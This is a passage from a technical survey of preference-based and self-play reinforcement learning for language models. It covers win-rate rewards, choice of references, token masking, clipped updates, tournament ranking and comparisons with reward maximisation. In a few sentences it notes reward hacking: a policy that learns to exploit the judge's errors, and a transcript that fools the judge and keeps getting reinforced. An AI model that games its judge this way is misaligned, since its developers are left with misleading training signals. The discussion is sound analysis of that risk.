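where v is 1 if τ wins and 0 if it loses. The minus sign matters. If τ wins, the update raises the probability of τ and lowers that of τ', which is right, because τ' scored 0 against τ. Differentiating the win rate through both sides would put a plus sign there instead, and the expected update would be zero.

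Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* that a related mistake can occur even in code that never differentiates through an opponent. It happens in a zero-sum game when GRPO scores the same output as both players and puts the two rewards, r and −r, in the same group. Both rewards multiply the same log-probability gradient, so their contributions cancel, leaving only a KL term again. The equivalent error with preferences would be to credit a rollout with both P(τ, τ') = 0.8 and P(τ', τ) = 0.2, which add up to 1 whichever rollout wins. The proof doesn't apply to training with separate copies of the policy. Nie and colleagues avoided the problem by scoring each output on how close it came to the game's equilibrium.

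### The average training score stays near one half

Freezing the snapshot restores the gradient, but the average training score still returns to 0.5 at the start of each round. In the router example, a round that raises p from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the score to 0.54. The next round's snapshot also asks 60% of the time, so the score starts at 0.5 again. By the time the model asks 90% of the time, its win rate against the original snapshot would be 0.66, but a plot of the training score would look flat.

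By contrast, when a model trains on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, the average reward rises as the model learns to solve more of them, so developers can see progress in the training curve.

The flat score also appears in games with real winners. *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) reports that a language agent won nearly 50% of its games against itself and 56.59% against an opponent that moved at random. Against a search program that simulates possible continuations before each move, it won between 5.40% and 35.24%, depending on how many simulations the program could run. Only the results against other opponents show how well the agent played.

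An opponent used to measure progress also has to be strong enough to reveal differences between good models. Munos and colleagues trained several models to summarise texts and had PaLM 2 Large, a Google model, compare their summaries. The version trained by self-play beat the common starting model in 98.3% of comparisons, and another version, trained specifically to beat the starting model, did so in 94.3%. The difference looks small because both rates were close to the maximum. When the two versions were compared directly, the self-play version won 78.9% of the comparisons.

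Developers face the same problem when they decide which checkpoint to keep. *S-SPPO* (2026), a method for single responses, keeps the checkpoint with the highest average win rate on held-out prompts. The wins are judged by PairRM, the same small preference model that supplies the training preferences. The win rate can therefore show whether the model generalises to new prompts, but not whether it has learned to exploit PairRM's errors.

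### References must not depend on the rollout

In the four-reference example, the snapshot generated the references from the input alone, not from A or B. The derivation depends on this because the average of P(τ, τ') equals the win rate against the snapshot only if τ' is sampled from the snapshot independently of τ.

Pairing each rollout with the most similar reference available can make comparisons less informative, even if the developer intends the opposite. In the router example, this would match rollouts that ask with references that ask, and direct answers with direct answers. Every comparison would be a tie, so the model would never learn the judge's strong preference between the two behaviours.

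Matching rollouts with references of similar quality can even reverse the update. In the third kind of rollout, the assistant asks which router the user owns and then ignores the reply. The judge scores a direct answer 0.8 against this kind of rollout, and scores a rollout that makes good use of the question 0.9 against a direct answer. But if direct answers are always compared with rollouts that ignore the reply, and rollouts that make good use of the question are always compared with equally good ones, the direct answers score 0.8 and the better rollouts score 0.5. Training would then favour direct answers.

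Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, prove a general version of this condition. They train agents that answer questions by searching and reading documents. To value one decision, they restore the tools to their earlier state, try an alternative action, and let a frozen copy of the agent finish both branches. The difference between the two final scores is the credit for the decision. Their theorem states that this credit gives the correct policy gradient if the alternative depends only on the history before the decision. The reason is the same as for subtracting ½: given the history, the reference value is a constant, and a constant times the log-probability gradient averages to zero. If the reference also depends on the chosen action a, the update gains an extra term

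−E[ Σₜ ∇ log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) · B(hₜ, aₜ) ]

where B is the reference value. In general this term isn't zero.

In one counterexample, the policy makes a single decision between two actions, worth 0 and 1. It picks the better action with probability p, and the true gradient of the expected score with respect to the logit of p is p · (1 − p), or 0.25 at p = 0.5. If the reference always copies the chosen action, the difference in score is always zero, so the update is wrongly zero even though each difference is measured accurately.

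For whole interactions, the history before the first output is the starting input x, so references may depend on nothing else in the rollout. A reference that branches off halfway through a conversation can be used to judge only the outputs after the branch, because it also contains the earlier ones.

Using every rollout in a group as a reference for the others meets the condition, since the model samples each one independently. But a rollout shouldn't be its own reference, because that comparison would always be a tie, and including it in a group of four would shrink every advantage by a quarter.

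The theorem describes an average over many samples and applies to the model that collected them. Meng and colleagues stress that it doesn't guarantee any particular update will improve the agent. Too large a step, or a batch with unlucky verdicts, can make the model worse even when the references are chosen correctly.

### Masking text the model did not write

The sum in the formula covers only the model's outputs, but a transcript is stored as one sequence of tokens, with the user's replies and the tools' results between the model's messages. The model can compute a probability for any of these tokens, including the ones it didn't write, so code that sums over the whole sequence would also train it to predict the user's replies in winning conversations.

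To keep text the model didn't write out of the update, the trainer stores a mask with a 1 for each token the model generated and a 0 for every other token, and multiplies each token's log-probability by its mask value. Suppose the model writes a search request and a summary totaling 100 tokens, and the search returns a 2,000-token web page. Without the mask, about 95% of the terms in the update would come from the page. The model still reads the page, since the mask changes only which tokens count in the update.

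Shani, Lang and colleagues say these tokens from outside the model separate true multi-turn training from methods that apply a single-turn loss token by token. The KL penalty needs the same mask, because the model shouldn't be penalized for a user's unusual reply.

Some agents can output only valid tool commands, because the software blocks any token that would break the required format. Meng and colleagues apply the same restriction whenever they recompute the probability of an action during training. Otherwise they would be comparing probabilities computed over two different sets of options.

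### Several updates from one batch

Generating and judging rollouts uses a lot of resources, so many trainers take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the model differs from the snapshot that produced the rollouts. A rollout that the snapshot sampled 50% of the time might now have a probability of 60%, so the batch underrepresents it.

An importance ratio corrects for this by weighting each rollout:

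ρ(τ) = π_θ(τ) / π_k(τ)

In the router example, when p moves from 0.5 to 0.6, rollouts that ask a question have a ratio of 1.2 and direct answers have a ratio of 0.8. The weighted average of their win rates is 0.5 · 1.2 · 0.7 + 0.5 · 0.8 · 0.3 = 0.54, which matches the model's true win rate at p = 0.6. The trainer can compute this average without new rollouts or verdicts.

The reference rollouts don't need a ratio because the objective defines them as samples from the snapshot, and they remain so for the whole round. When each rollout in a group is both scored and used as a reference, the ratio applies only when the rollout is being scored.

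Ratios for long interactions can become extreme. If each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the ratio for the whole rollout is 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000, and this one rollout would dominate the update. Trainers therefore usually compute a ratio for a smaller unit, such as a token or a complete action, and limit how much it can matter. For a unit with ratio R and advantage A, the clipped objective that Meng and colleagues use is

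min( R · A, clip(R, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

where clip(R, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) is R itself, or the nearer limit if R lies outside the range. With ε = 0.2, consider rollout A from the example, whose advantage is +0.15. Once one of its actions has become 20% more likely, the expression stays at 0.18, and the action gets no further push. For rollout B, with an advantage of −0.15, the push stops when an action has become 20% less likely. If an action in B has become more likely by accident, the clipping doesn't apply, and the update can still correct the mistake.

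The update only approximates the gradient of J_k, both because of clipping and because ratios are computed for single actions. The approximation is good while the model stays close to the snapshot, so trainers collect a new batch after a few updates. Meng and colleagues go over each batch only once.

*Elo-Evolve* (2026) uses the clipped objective with comparisons of single responses. The binary reward indicates whether a response beat an opponent's response to the same prompt. The method normalises these rewards within a group, applies the ratio to the whole response, and subtracts a KL penalty for diverging from a fixed policy.

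### The complete loop and Self-Play Preference Optimization

The pieces fit together as follows:

```
repeat for rounds k = 0, 1, 2, ...
    snapshot = frozen copy of model

    for each starting input x in the batch:
        rollouts   = run snapshot from x, n times
        references = run snapshot from x, m times, with fresh randomness
        for each rollout τ:
            win_rate  = average of P(τ, τ') over the references τ'
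            advantage = win_rate − 1/2

    repeat for a few updates:
        for each token the model wrote in each rollout:
            R    = probability under model / probability under snapshot
            gain = min(R · advantage, clip(R, 1−ε, 1+ε) · advantage)
        objective = average gain − β · KL(model ‖ anchor)
        change the model's parameters one step along the gradient
```

The snapshot, the references, the verdicts and the advantages are all constants during the updates.

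Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), the method that Swamy and colleagues introduced, has this form. The reward for a trajectory is its average preference over trajectories from the current policy. On their scale from −1 to 1, that reward is

r_k(τ) = E[ S(τ, τ') ] = 2 · ( w_k(τ) − ½ )

which is twice the advantage in the loop above. The subtraction of ½ is already part of the scale. Rollouts A and B from the example would have rewards of +0.3 and −0.3.

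For tasks with varying prompts, Swamy and colleagues describe a loop that samples at least two trajectories from the same prompt and sets each one's reward to its average preference over the others. The loop divides each reward equally among the steps of its trajectory and passes the results to a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, so existing software needs little change.

In their experiments, Swamy and colleagues used a version that needs only one new trajectory per update. Their control tasks, such as moving a simulated robot, have no prompt, so any trajectory can serve as a reference for any other. The program kept a queue of recent trajectories, typically between 10 and 100, and compared each new one with the whole queue. The references therefore came from several recent policies instead of just the current one. A chatbot can't share a queue across prompts, because an answer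 about routers is not a useful reference for an answer about chemistry. Swamy and colleagues left testing the version with prompts to future work.

The win rate is a reward that depends on the policy. When the snapshot in the router example asks half the time, a rollout that asks has a win rate of 0.7. Once the snapshot asks 90% of the time, the same transcript has a win rate of 0.54, because most of the rollouts it is compared with now ask too. The win rate of a direct answer falls from 0.3 to 0.14, so the gap between the two behaviours stays at 0.4. Because the reward changes with the model, the method takes small steps and then measures the win rates again. Swamy and colleagues prove that, over many rounds, the average of the policies approaches a minimax winner, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

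Later work has applied the same reward to language models. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to write long texts, includes a baseline that compares every pair of answers to a query and uses each answer's win rate as its reward in GRPO. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) trains a version of Google's Gemma 4 on moral arguments with eight answers per prompt. It compares all 28 pairs in both orders, for 56 judgments per prompt, and counts a pair as a tie if the verdict changes with the order.

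In that project, the model being trained is also the judge, so each update changes both the rollouts and the preference measure. A rise in the model's win rate against a fixed opponent could mean that its arguments have improved or that the way it judges has changed. Telling the two apart requires a judge that doesn't change during training.

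## What should a sampled interaction be compared with?

A win rate depends on the reference rollouts as much as on the rollout that the judge is evaluating. A tutoring session might win 95% of its comparisons with the original model's sessions but only 50% of its comparisons with the current model's. The usual training loop takes its references from a fresh snapshot, but developers have other options:

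| Source of references | What the win rate measures | What happens as the model improves |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | Progress since training began | It rises towards 1 and stops separating good rollouts from better ones |
| A snapshot refreshed every round | Standing among the model's current rollouts | Its average returns to ½ each round |
| An older or averaged snapshot | Progress over a recent stretch of training | Its average stays above ½ while the model keeps improving |
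| A mixture of snapshot and anchor policy | Current standing blended with total progress | The anchor policy's share becomes uninformative |
| A queue of past rollouts | Standing against recent rollouts | Its average stays slightly above ½, more so with a longer queue |
| Other rollouts in the same group | Standing within the group | Its average is always ½ |
| An outside reference answer | How often the model beats a fixed standard | It can start near 0 and end near 1 |

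If the trainer replaces the snapshot only every ten rounds, the model's average win rate against it climbs until the next replacement, then drops back to one half. A snapshot that averages the model's parameters over recent rounds lags behind the model by a steadier amount.

The average win rate also moves away from one half when the references are a mixture of rollouts from the current policy and the anchor policy. Suppose a quarter of the references come from the anchor policy, and a typical rollout beats those 98% of the time. Its overall win rate is 0.75 · 0.5 + 0.25 · 0.98 = 0.62, so the trainer should subtract the group's mean instead of ½. Munos and colleagues use a blend of the two policies in their Nash-MD algorithm, for reasons related to circular preferences.

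### References that are too weak or too strong

A fixed opponent provides little training signal once the model nearly always beats it. Suppose the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, and two rollouts have hidden scores half a point above and half a point below the original model's typical score. Their win rates against the original model are 0.62 and 0.38. If training raises both scores by four points, the win rates become 0.99 and 0.97. One rollout is still a point better than the other, but the difference between their win rates has shrunk from 0.24 to 0.02. If the judge compares each rollout with four references from the original model, there is an 85% chance that both rollouts win all four comparisons, in which case the update treats them as equally good.

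An opponent that is far too strong causes the same problem, because every rollout loses. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained travel-planning agents and tested them against reference plans from strong commercial models. One experiment started from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, without first fine-tuning it on examples. On location searches, the model initially scored 0 against the reference plans, so a reward based on beating them would have given it nothing to learn from. Comparing the model's own attempts with each other still distinguished better ones from worse ones, and its score against the reference plans peaked at 71% at step 160.

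Writing-Zero (Jia et al.) first considered keeping the best response from one round as the reference for the next, but rejected this because the model improved so much during training that a stored response soon became a weak baseline.

### When the rollouts are all alike

Fresh references from the model's own snapshot are never too weak or too strong, but they can be too similar to the rollouts. In the router example, suppose that in only 1% of rollouts the model asks which router the user owns. In 96% of groups of four, no rollout contains the question, every comparison is a tie, and the model learns nothing, even though the judge would strongly prefer a rollout that contained it.

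Changing the references wouldn't solve this, because four identical rollouts would still get identical win rates against an outside answer. The model has to produce more varied rollouts, for example by sampling at a higher temperature, which makes its choices more random. Larger groups also help, since 15% of groups of 16 would contain at least one question, compared with 4% of groups of four.

Many comparisons can end in ties even when the model hasn't become nearly deterministic. In the training run for *Open Rubric System*, ties rose to 45% of comparisons. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are, fell at first, then rose and settled at a higher level.

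An automatic test that records only pass or fail can also give different rollouts the same score. If every attempt at a programming task fails, a judge may still find that some came closer. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) has the model compare its attempts at a software task only with others that had the same test result. The best failing attempt could then get a higher win rate than a mediocre passing one, so the method limits the comparison reward to keep passing attempts ahead of failing ones.

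*AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound, instead compares each attempt with all the others in its group, including those with wrong answers. A copy of the model judges the comparisons. The method adds each attempt's win rate to its reward for a correct answer and weights the two equally.

### A queue of past rollouts

For their control experiments, Swamy and colleagues used a queue in which each new trajectory replaces the oldest. A longer queue gives a less noisy win rate but contains older behaviour. The queue held 10 trajectories for some control tasks, 100 where the preferences were noisier, and 1,000 for a toy problem with three options.

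Stored win rates also go out of date as the policy improves, which matters in the control tasks because the learning algorithm there trains repeatedly on stored experience. When Swamy and colleagues lengthened the queue to 100, they also cut the stored experience from 1 million entries to 100,000 so that the preference information wouldn't become too stale.

The number of judge calls equals the number of trajectories times the queue length. One set of experiments required 1 million calls, compared with 2.5 million for the baseline that fitted a reward model. Making this many calls was practical because the judge was a simple formula. A language model reading long transcripts would need far more compute.

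The queue works only if every rollout starts from the same situation. A chatbot's prompts vary, and keeping a separate queue for each prompt wouldn't help much. If training cycles through 10,000 prompts, even the newest stored rollout for a prompt was generated 10,000 prompts earlier, so each prompt needs fresh references.

### How many references are enough?

If each verdict is a win or a loss, and a rollout's true win rate is w, the variance of the estimate from K independent references is

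Var = w(1 − w) / K

Take two rollouts with true win rates of 0.6 and 0.4, each compared with its own K references. The last three columns show how often the estimates put them in the right order, tie them or reverse them:

| K | Variance | Standard deviation | Right order | Tied | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 59% | 23% | 17% |
| 16 | 0.015 | 0.12 | 84% | 7% | 9% |

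Using four references instead of one mostly turns ties into correct orderings and hardly affects how often the order is wrong. Even one reference gives the right order more than twice as often as the wrong one, so training with K = 1 can work if it averages over enough prompts. With a fixed budget for judging, developers must choose between more references per rollout and more rollouts.

The variance comes partly from which references the snapshot produces and partly from randomness in the judge's verdicts. In the router example, a rollout that asks the question has a win rate of 0.7 when the snapshot asks half the time. The variance of a single verdict is 0.21, of which 0.04 comes from the choice of reference and 0.17 from the judge. Averaging four verdicts reduces the total to 0.053 if each uses a different reference, but only to 0.083 if they all use the same one, because repeated judging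 doesn't average out the choice of reference. If the judge outputs its preference as a probability, the 0.17 disappears.

### The cost in judge calls

In a group of G rollouts, comparing every pair takes G(G − 1)/2 calls. Comparing all the others with one randomly chosen member takes G − 1. The seeded tournament in *ArenaRL* takes 2(G − 1), which also grows in proportion to G:

| Group size | All pairs | One random peer | Seeded tournament |
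|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 8 | 28 | 7 | 14 |
| 16 | 120 | 15 | 30 |

Judging each pair in both orders doubles the number of calls. The tournament takes as many calls as comparing all pairs in a group of four, but only a quarter as many in a group of 16. *IRPM* (2026) cites the quadratic growth of all-pairs comparison as a reason to train judges that score one response at a time.

All-pairs comparison is still efficient for small groups, because each verdict counts for two rollouts. Comparing eight rollouts with the same four separate references takes 32 calls and 12 generated rollouts. Comparing the eight with one another takes 28 calls, needs no extra rollouts, and gives each one seven references.

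### One random peer: Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization

The algorithm behind Writing-Zero, Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO), uses the cheapest of these schemes. For each prompt, the model writes a group of responses, and the trainer picks one at random as the reference. The judge compares the group with it, and each response gets an advantage of

A = +1 if it beats the reference, and −1 otherwise

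Every token in a response gets the same advantage. The reference is a random sample from a snapshot of the current policy, so if there are no ties, a response's average advantage over many reference draws is 2w − 1, where w is its win rate against that snapshot.

Jia and colleagues point out that these advantages average zero without any normalisation. That also requires no ties, because a tie counts as −1. If 20% of comparisons are ties, the average advantage is −0.2. The judge gives each response a decimal score from 0 to 10, so ties are unlikely when it judges once. In a variant with two votes, a response must win both, so a split verdict counts as a loss. Jia and colleagues leave open whether a split should count as 0 instead.

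Because the group shares one reference, an unusual choice also affects every response. If the trainer happens to pick the best of 16 responses as the reference, the second best gets the same −1 as the worst. BRPO therefore drops a prompt when the sum of the advantages divided by the group size is above 0.6 or below −0.6. With 16 responses, at least four advantages must be positive and at least four negative. If the judge ranked all 16 consistently, a random reference would be close enough to the top or bottom to trigger this filter for about 40% of prompts. The model would then learn nothing from those responses, even though they had already been generated and judged.

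Jia and colleagues tested BRPO mainly on Chinese creative writing. They trained Qwen3-32B-Base, a model without instruction tuning, to produce Writing-Zero, and an in-house model already fine-tuned on examples to produce Writing-R1. The baselines started from the same models but used GRPO with a conventional reward model:

| Model | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B-Base | 6.89 | 1.23 |
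| Base with reward model and GRPO | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Writing-Zero | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| In-house fine-tuned model | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Fine-tuned with reward model and GRPO | 8.77 | 3.69 |
| Writing-R1 | 8.68 | 3.93 |

The baselines did better on WritingBench, a public benchmark, and worse on the in-house test. Jia and colleagues disregard the score of 8.87 because the model that received it had begun to write largely unreadable text, which lowered its in-house score. The in-house scores come from another reward model, which the developers say agrees well with human ratings.

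People also compared responses to 166 prompts. Writing-R1 beat the fine-tuned model it started from 47 times, lost 13 times and tied 106 times, which is a clear improvement. Against the version trained with a reward model, it won 28 times, lost 18 times and tied 120 times, a difference that chance could easily explain. None of these tests isolates the effect of the choice of reference, because the baselines differed in both the judge and the algorithm.

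Asking the judge to vote several times on each pair helped only a little. With eight votes, its accuracy on one set of creative writing pairs rose from 57.5% to 59.2%. Training Writing-Zero with two votes raised its in-house score from 3.84 to 3.86.

Jia and several of the same colleagues at Alibaba later used BRPO at a larger scale in *Open Rubric System*, training a 235-billion-parameter model for 149 steps over about five days. They replaced the usual +1 or −1 with the judge's weighted score against the random reference, plus the bonuses for checkable requirements. The model averaged 71.3 on five public benchmarks, compared with 68.4 for one trained with a conventional reward model.

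### A seeded tournament: ArenaRL

A single random reference shows which rollouts are better than it, but it can't rank the ones that beat it. Zhang and colleagues, also at Alibaba, obtain a full ranking with a tournament in two stages:

1. The model produces one rollout by greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most likely next token. It samples the rest of the group at random. The judge compares each sampled rollout with the greedy one, and the scores give every rollout, including the greedy one, a seed.
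2. The rollouts enter a single-elimination tournament in which the highest seed meets the lowest, the second highest meets the second lowest, and so on. The final ranking depends on how far each rollout gets. Average scores from earlier comparisons break ties between rollouts that go out in the same round.

The seeding keeps the two best rollouts from meeting in the first round, where one would be eliminated and end up in the bottom half. With eight rollouts, each stage takes seven comparisons, and the judge reads every pair in both orders.

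A rollout's reward depends only on its rank:

r = 1 − rank / (N − 1)

where N is the group size and the best rollout has rank 0. This is the share of the other rollouts that rank below it. If the judge's preferences form a consistent ranking and the tournament recovers it, the reward is exactly the win rate that all-pairs comparison would give.

The trainer then normalises the rewards within the group, as GRPO does. With eight rollouts, the advantages are always about 1.53, 1.09, 0.65, 0.22 and their negatives. Eight nearly identical rollouts therefore produce as large an update as eight very different ones. BRPO would drop a group with too many ties, but a tournament always produces a winner, even when the differences are just noise.

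The greedy rollout also stays in the group and gets an advantage, although the model didn't sample it at random. The policy gradient assumes random samples, so the update is an approximation.

Zhang and colleagues compared five ways of ranking groups of eight. They tested the trained models on 250 travel-planning requests, measuring how often two judge models preferred their plans to the commercial models' reference plans, with ties excluded:

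| Method | Comparisons per group | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | None | 16.4% |
| Greedy rollout as the only reference | 7 | 27.8% |
| Swiss system | 12 | 28.3% |
| Double elimination, random seeding | 14 | 30.2% |
| Seeded single elimination | 14 | 32.5% |
| All pairs | 28 | 32.9% |

In the Swiss system, each round compares rollouts with the same record and eliminates none. Double elimination removes a rollout after two losses. Every method clearly improved on supervised fine-tuning. The ordering of the best three is less certain, because a win rate of about 32% on 250 requests has a standard error of roughly three percentage points. The result supports the claim that the seeded tournament performs nearly as well as comparing all pairs, with half as many comparisons, but not that it beats double elimination.

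Larger groups made more difference, raising the win rate from 20.8% with two rollouts per group to 32.5% with eight and 41.8% with 16. Part of this gain may come from training on more rollouts in total, since the number of groups appears to have stayed the same.

With groups of 16, the tournament also did much better than two algorithms that used pointwise scores, GRPO and GSPO. GRPO reached 16.4% on the travel requests, no better than supervised fine-tuning. GSPO, a related algorithm that computes one importance ratio for a whole response, reached 17.2%. On three writing benchmarks, the tournament-trained model averaged 80.3, compared with 73.6 for GRPO and 73.0 for GSPO.

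On 100 research tasks, the tournament-trained model won 64.3% of comparisons, and the models trained with GRPO and GSPO each won 25.2%. These figures count only tasks on which the model produced a valid answer, which were 99 for the tournament-trained model, 17 for GRPO and 21 for GSPO.

The gaps are large, but they don't measure the effect of the tournament alone. The tournament's judge was given the reasoning and tool calls as well as the answer, while the judge for GRPO and GSPO scored only the answer. The training judge, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, was also one of the two judges in the agent tests. Zhang and colleagues report that the automated evaluations agreed with human evaluations 73.9% of the time. They also applied the method to data from Amap, Alibaba's map service, where the main business metric for open-ended travel planning rose from 69% to 80%.

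### A reference policy with a deliberately different opponent

In *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, Jia (2026) deals with similar rollouts by training a second policy, called the enhancer. (This is a different Jia from the lead author of the Writing-Zero paper.) At the start of each round, the previous round's policy becomes the reference policy. The enhancer learns to write responses that differ from the reference policy's in ways that earlier comparisons haven't covered. GPT-4 then compares one response from each policy.

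The verdicts don't become win rates. They train a reward model, and because a limited set of comparisons is compatible with many reward functions, the method considers a whole set R of plausible ones. It chooses the new policy by

maximising over π the minimum over r in R of [ J(π, r) − J(π_ref, r) ]

where J(π, r) is the policy's expected score under reward function r, and π_ref is the reference policy. Suppose there are two plausible reward functions. One candidate policy improves on the reference policy by 3 points under the first but loses 1 point under the second. Another improves by 1 point and 0.5 points. The method chooses the second candidate, because its worst case is still an improvement.

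Jia tested the method on five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, using single responses rather than long interactions. After 300 rounds with 32 comparisons each, the better of two versions raised LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy from 48.4% to 57.6%. An online version of DPO, which trains directly on pairs of responses, reached 50.8% after the same number of rounds. With Qwen2-7B, the method reached 72.4% and online DPO reached 67.2%.

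When Jia removed the enhancer and drew both responses from the reference policy, accuracy levelled off at a lower value. This fits the idea that comparisons between similar responses are less informative. Replacing the worst-case objective with ordinary reward-model training lowered accuracy more, so the choice of opponent accounts for only part of the method's gain.

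## How does this differ from scoring each interaction on its own?

With one particular preference measure, there is no difference. Suppose each rollout has a reward r(τ), and the judge reports how much more one rollout earned than another:

P(τ, τ') = r(τ) − r(τ')

Unlike the usual measures, this one puts a tie at 0 and has no upper or lower limit. Let b be the average reward of the snapshot's rollouts from the same input. Then

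E[ P(τ, τ') ] = r(τ) − b, with τ' drawn from π_k

∇J = E[ ( r(τ) − b ) · ∇ log p_θ(τ | x) ]

∇J = E[ r(τ) · ∇ log p_θ(τ | x) ]

The last step holds because b is the same for every rollout, and subtracting a constant doesn't change the expected gradient. The objective is then ordinary reward maximisation, with the reference rollouts supplying only a baseline.

The same is true of a group whose members serve as references for each other. If four rollouts earn rewards of 8, 6, 4 and 2, the best one exceeds the others by 4 on average, and exceeds the group's mean of 5 by 3. This ratio of 4 to 3 is the same for every rollout in the group, so comparing each reward with the others differs from subtracting the mean only in step size.

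Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, made this derivation in the opposite direction. They started from the ordinary policy gradient with the average reward as its baseline, and rearranged it until only the difference between two responses' rewards remained. Leaving out importance ratios and clipping, their update for two responses to the same prompt is

½ · ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) · ( ∇ log π_θ(y₁) − ∇ log π_θ(y₂) )

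Their algorithm, P3O, was meant to replace Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then the standard choice for RLHF. PPO trains a second network, the value function, to predict the expected reward. P3O uses the other response as the baseline instead.

Comparisons provide information only about the differences between scores. Adding 100 to every score for one prompt doesn't change P3O's update, but it can change PPO's, as Wu and colleagues prove, because the value function's initial prediction is then 100 further off. On Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, GPT-4 preferred P3O's answers to PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons. Both algorithms used the same reward model, so the gain came from a better way of estimating the update. Subtracting a group's mean reward also cancels any constant added to the scores, so a pointwise method can have this benefit too.

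### What a bounded measure changes

A measure that runs from 0 to 1 changes the update. Suppose the snapshot produces three rollouts equally often, with rewards of 0, 1 and 10. A pointwise method can subtract the mean reward, 3.67, from each. A logistic measure uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the difference in reward between two rollouts into a chance of winning. A win-or-lose measure gives 1 to the rollout with the higher reward, 0 to the other, and ½ to each in a tie.

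| Reward | Reward minus mean | Win rate, logistic measure | Win rate, win-or-lose measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.67 | 0.256 | 0.167 |
| 1 | −2.67 | 0.410 | 0.500 |
| 10 | +6.33 | 0.833 | 0.833 |

For example, the middle rollout's logistic win rate is the average of three values: 0.731 against a reward of 0, 0.5 against an equal reward, and 0.0001 against a reward of 10.

Subtracting ½ from the win rates gives the advantages. All three methods push the best rollout up and the worst one down, but they differ on the middle one. Training on rewards pushes it down nearly three quarters as hard as it pushes down the worst. The logistic measure pushes it down a little over a third as hard, and the win-or-lose measure pushes it neither up nor down.

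If the best rollout had earned 1,000 instead of 10, its reward minus the mean would be 666, but both of its win rates would still be 0.833. Win rates saturate, so once a rollout wins almost every comparison, a higher score adds almost nothing to its update. An advantage computed from win rates can't exceed ½, whereas a single extreme reward can dominate a batch when rewards are used directly.

When an extreme score is a mistake, saturation limits the damage from any one update, but it doesn't correct the judge. A transcript that fools the judge will still have the highest win rate each time the model produces it, so training can reinforce the trick over many rounds.

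### Do rewards and win rates favour the same behaviour?

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, treat reward maximisation and win-rate maximisation as members of one family. Each member maximises an average of the form

E[ h( P(τ, τ') ) ]

where P is the probability of winning and h is any strictly increasing function. Leaving P as it is gives the ordinary win rate. Taking h to be the logit, log( P / (1 − P) ), undoes the logistic function. Under Bradley-Terry, the logit of P is r(τ) − r(τ'), so this choice leads back to ordinary reward maximisation.

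The logit stretches differences between probabilities near 0 or 1. Winning probabilities of 0.9999 and 0.99995 contribute almost equally to a win rate, but their rewards differ by about 0.69. The logit also can't be applied to a single verdict, because a win counts as a probability of 1, whose logit is infinite. A trainer who wants to maximise reward therefore has to estimate the probabilities or the rewards first, while a win rate can be calculated directly from wins and losses.

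Zhang and Ranganath prove that this family contains the only evaluations of a model that meet two conditions. First, when there is only one possible input, one output and one reference, a higher probability of winning must mean a higher value. Second, each input, output and reference must count in proportion to how often it occurs. So a model that behaves like A 30% of the time and like B 70% of the time must be worth 0.3 times A's value plus 0.7 times B's. Accuracy at ranking a fixed set of responses fails the second condition, because the model might rarely write those responses.

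A developer who cares about the variety of a model's answers, or about its worst 1% of conversations, has a reason to reject the second condition. The theorem is also not a reason to prefer pairwise judges over pointwise ones, because standard RLHF belongs to the family too.

Zhang and Ranganath also show that if preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly and there is no KL penalty, every choice of h leads to the same best policy. That policy always produces the output with the highest reward, which is also the best output against any reference. With a KL penalty, the choice of h affects how far the model moves from the anchor policy, because it changes how much a better output is worth relative to the penalty.

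Interactions add another complication, because a model can choose what it writes but not how the user responds. For example, a car dealer might have two sales strategies. The safe one always makes a profit of 3, while the risky one makes 10 in 40% of conversations and nothing in the rest, for an average of 4. Reward maximisation favours the risky strategy. But the safe strategy wins 60% of comparisons under the win-or-lose measure and 57% under the logistic measure, so training on win rates favours it. This happens even though the logistic preferences between individual conversations follow Bradley-Terry exactly.

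If the dealer wants the highest total profit, the win rate is the wrong objective. It fits better when the scores reliably show which conversation went better but not by how much. This is often true of conversation quality scores, but not of prices and profits.

The choice of objective may matter less in practice than these examples suggest. Zhang and Ranganath found that win-rate optimisation, which they define broadly enough to include RLHF, performed worse than expected from its theoretical advantages because it was hard to optimise. Optimisation success predicted performance better than the choice of objective did. They recommend training with several random seeds.

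### Experiments with a known reward

In 2024, Lang and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in an environment that does have a natural score. One language model plays a car dealer and another plays the customer. A third extracts the sale price from the transcript, and this price is the reward. For preference training, a Bradley-Terry formula converted the prices of two conversations into a preference. The table gives the average price score over five runs:

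| Feedback during training | Training on rewards | Training on preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Directly from the price | 58.4 | 57.1 |
| From a model fitted to preference data | 53.2 | 58.6 |

The 95% confidence intervals are at most ±0.3. Training directly on the price worked slightly better when the price was available, which is unsurprising because a preference contains less information than the two prices it is based on.

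When both methods had to rely on a fitted model, preference training performed much better, even though the reward model had the advantage of being based on the Bradley-Terry formula that generated the preferences. Lang and colleagues tentatively suggest that a preference model may generalise better than a reward model.

This doesn't easily explain why preference training did better with the fitted model, at 58.6, than with the true preferences that the model was imitating, at 57.1. The fitted model can't contain more information about the price than the price itself, so some other property of its feedback must have helped. The experiment shows that preference training can beat a fitted reward even when the reward model's assumption is correct, but results from one environment aren't enough to tell how often this happens. The dealer was also a small model, with 770 million parameters.

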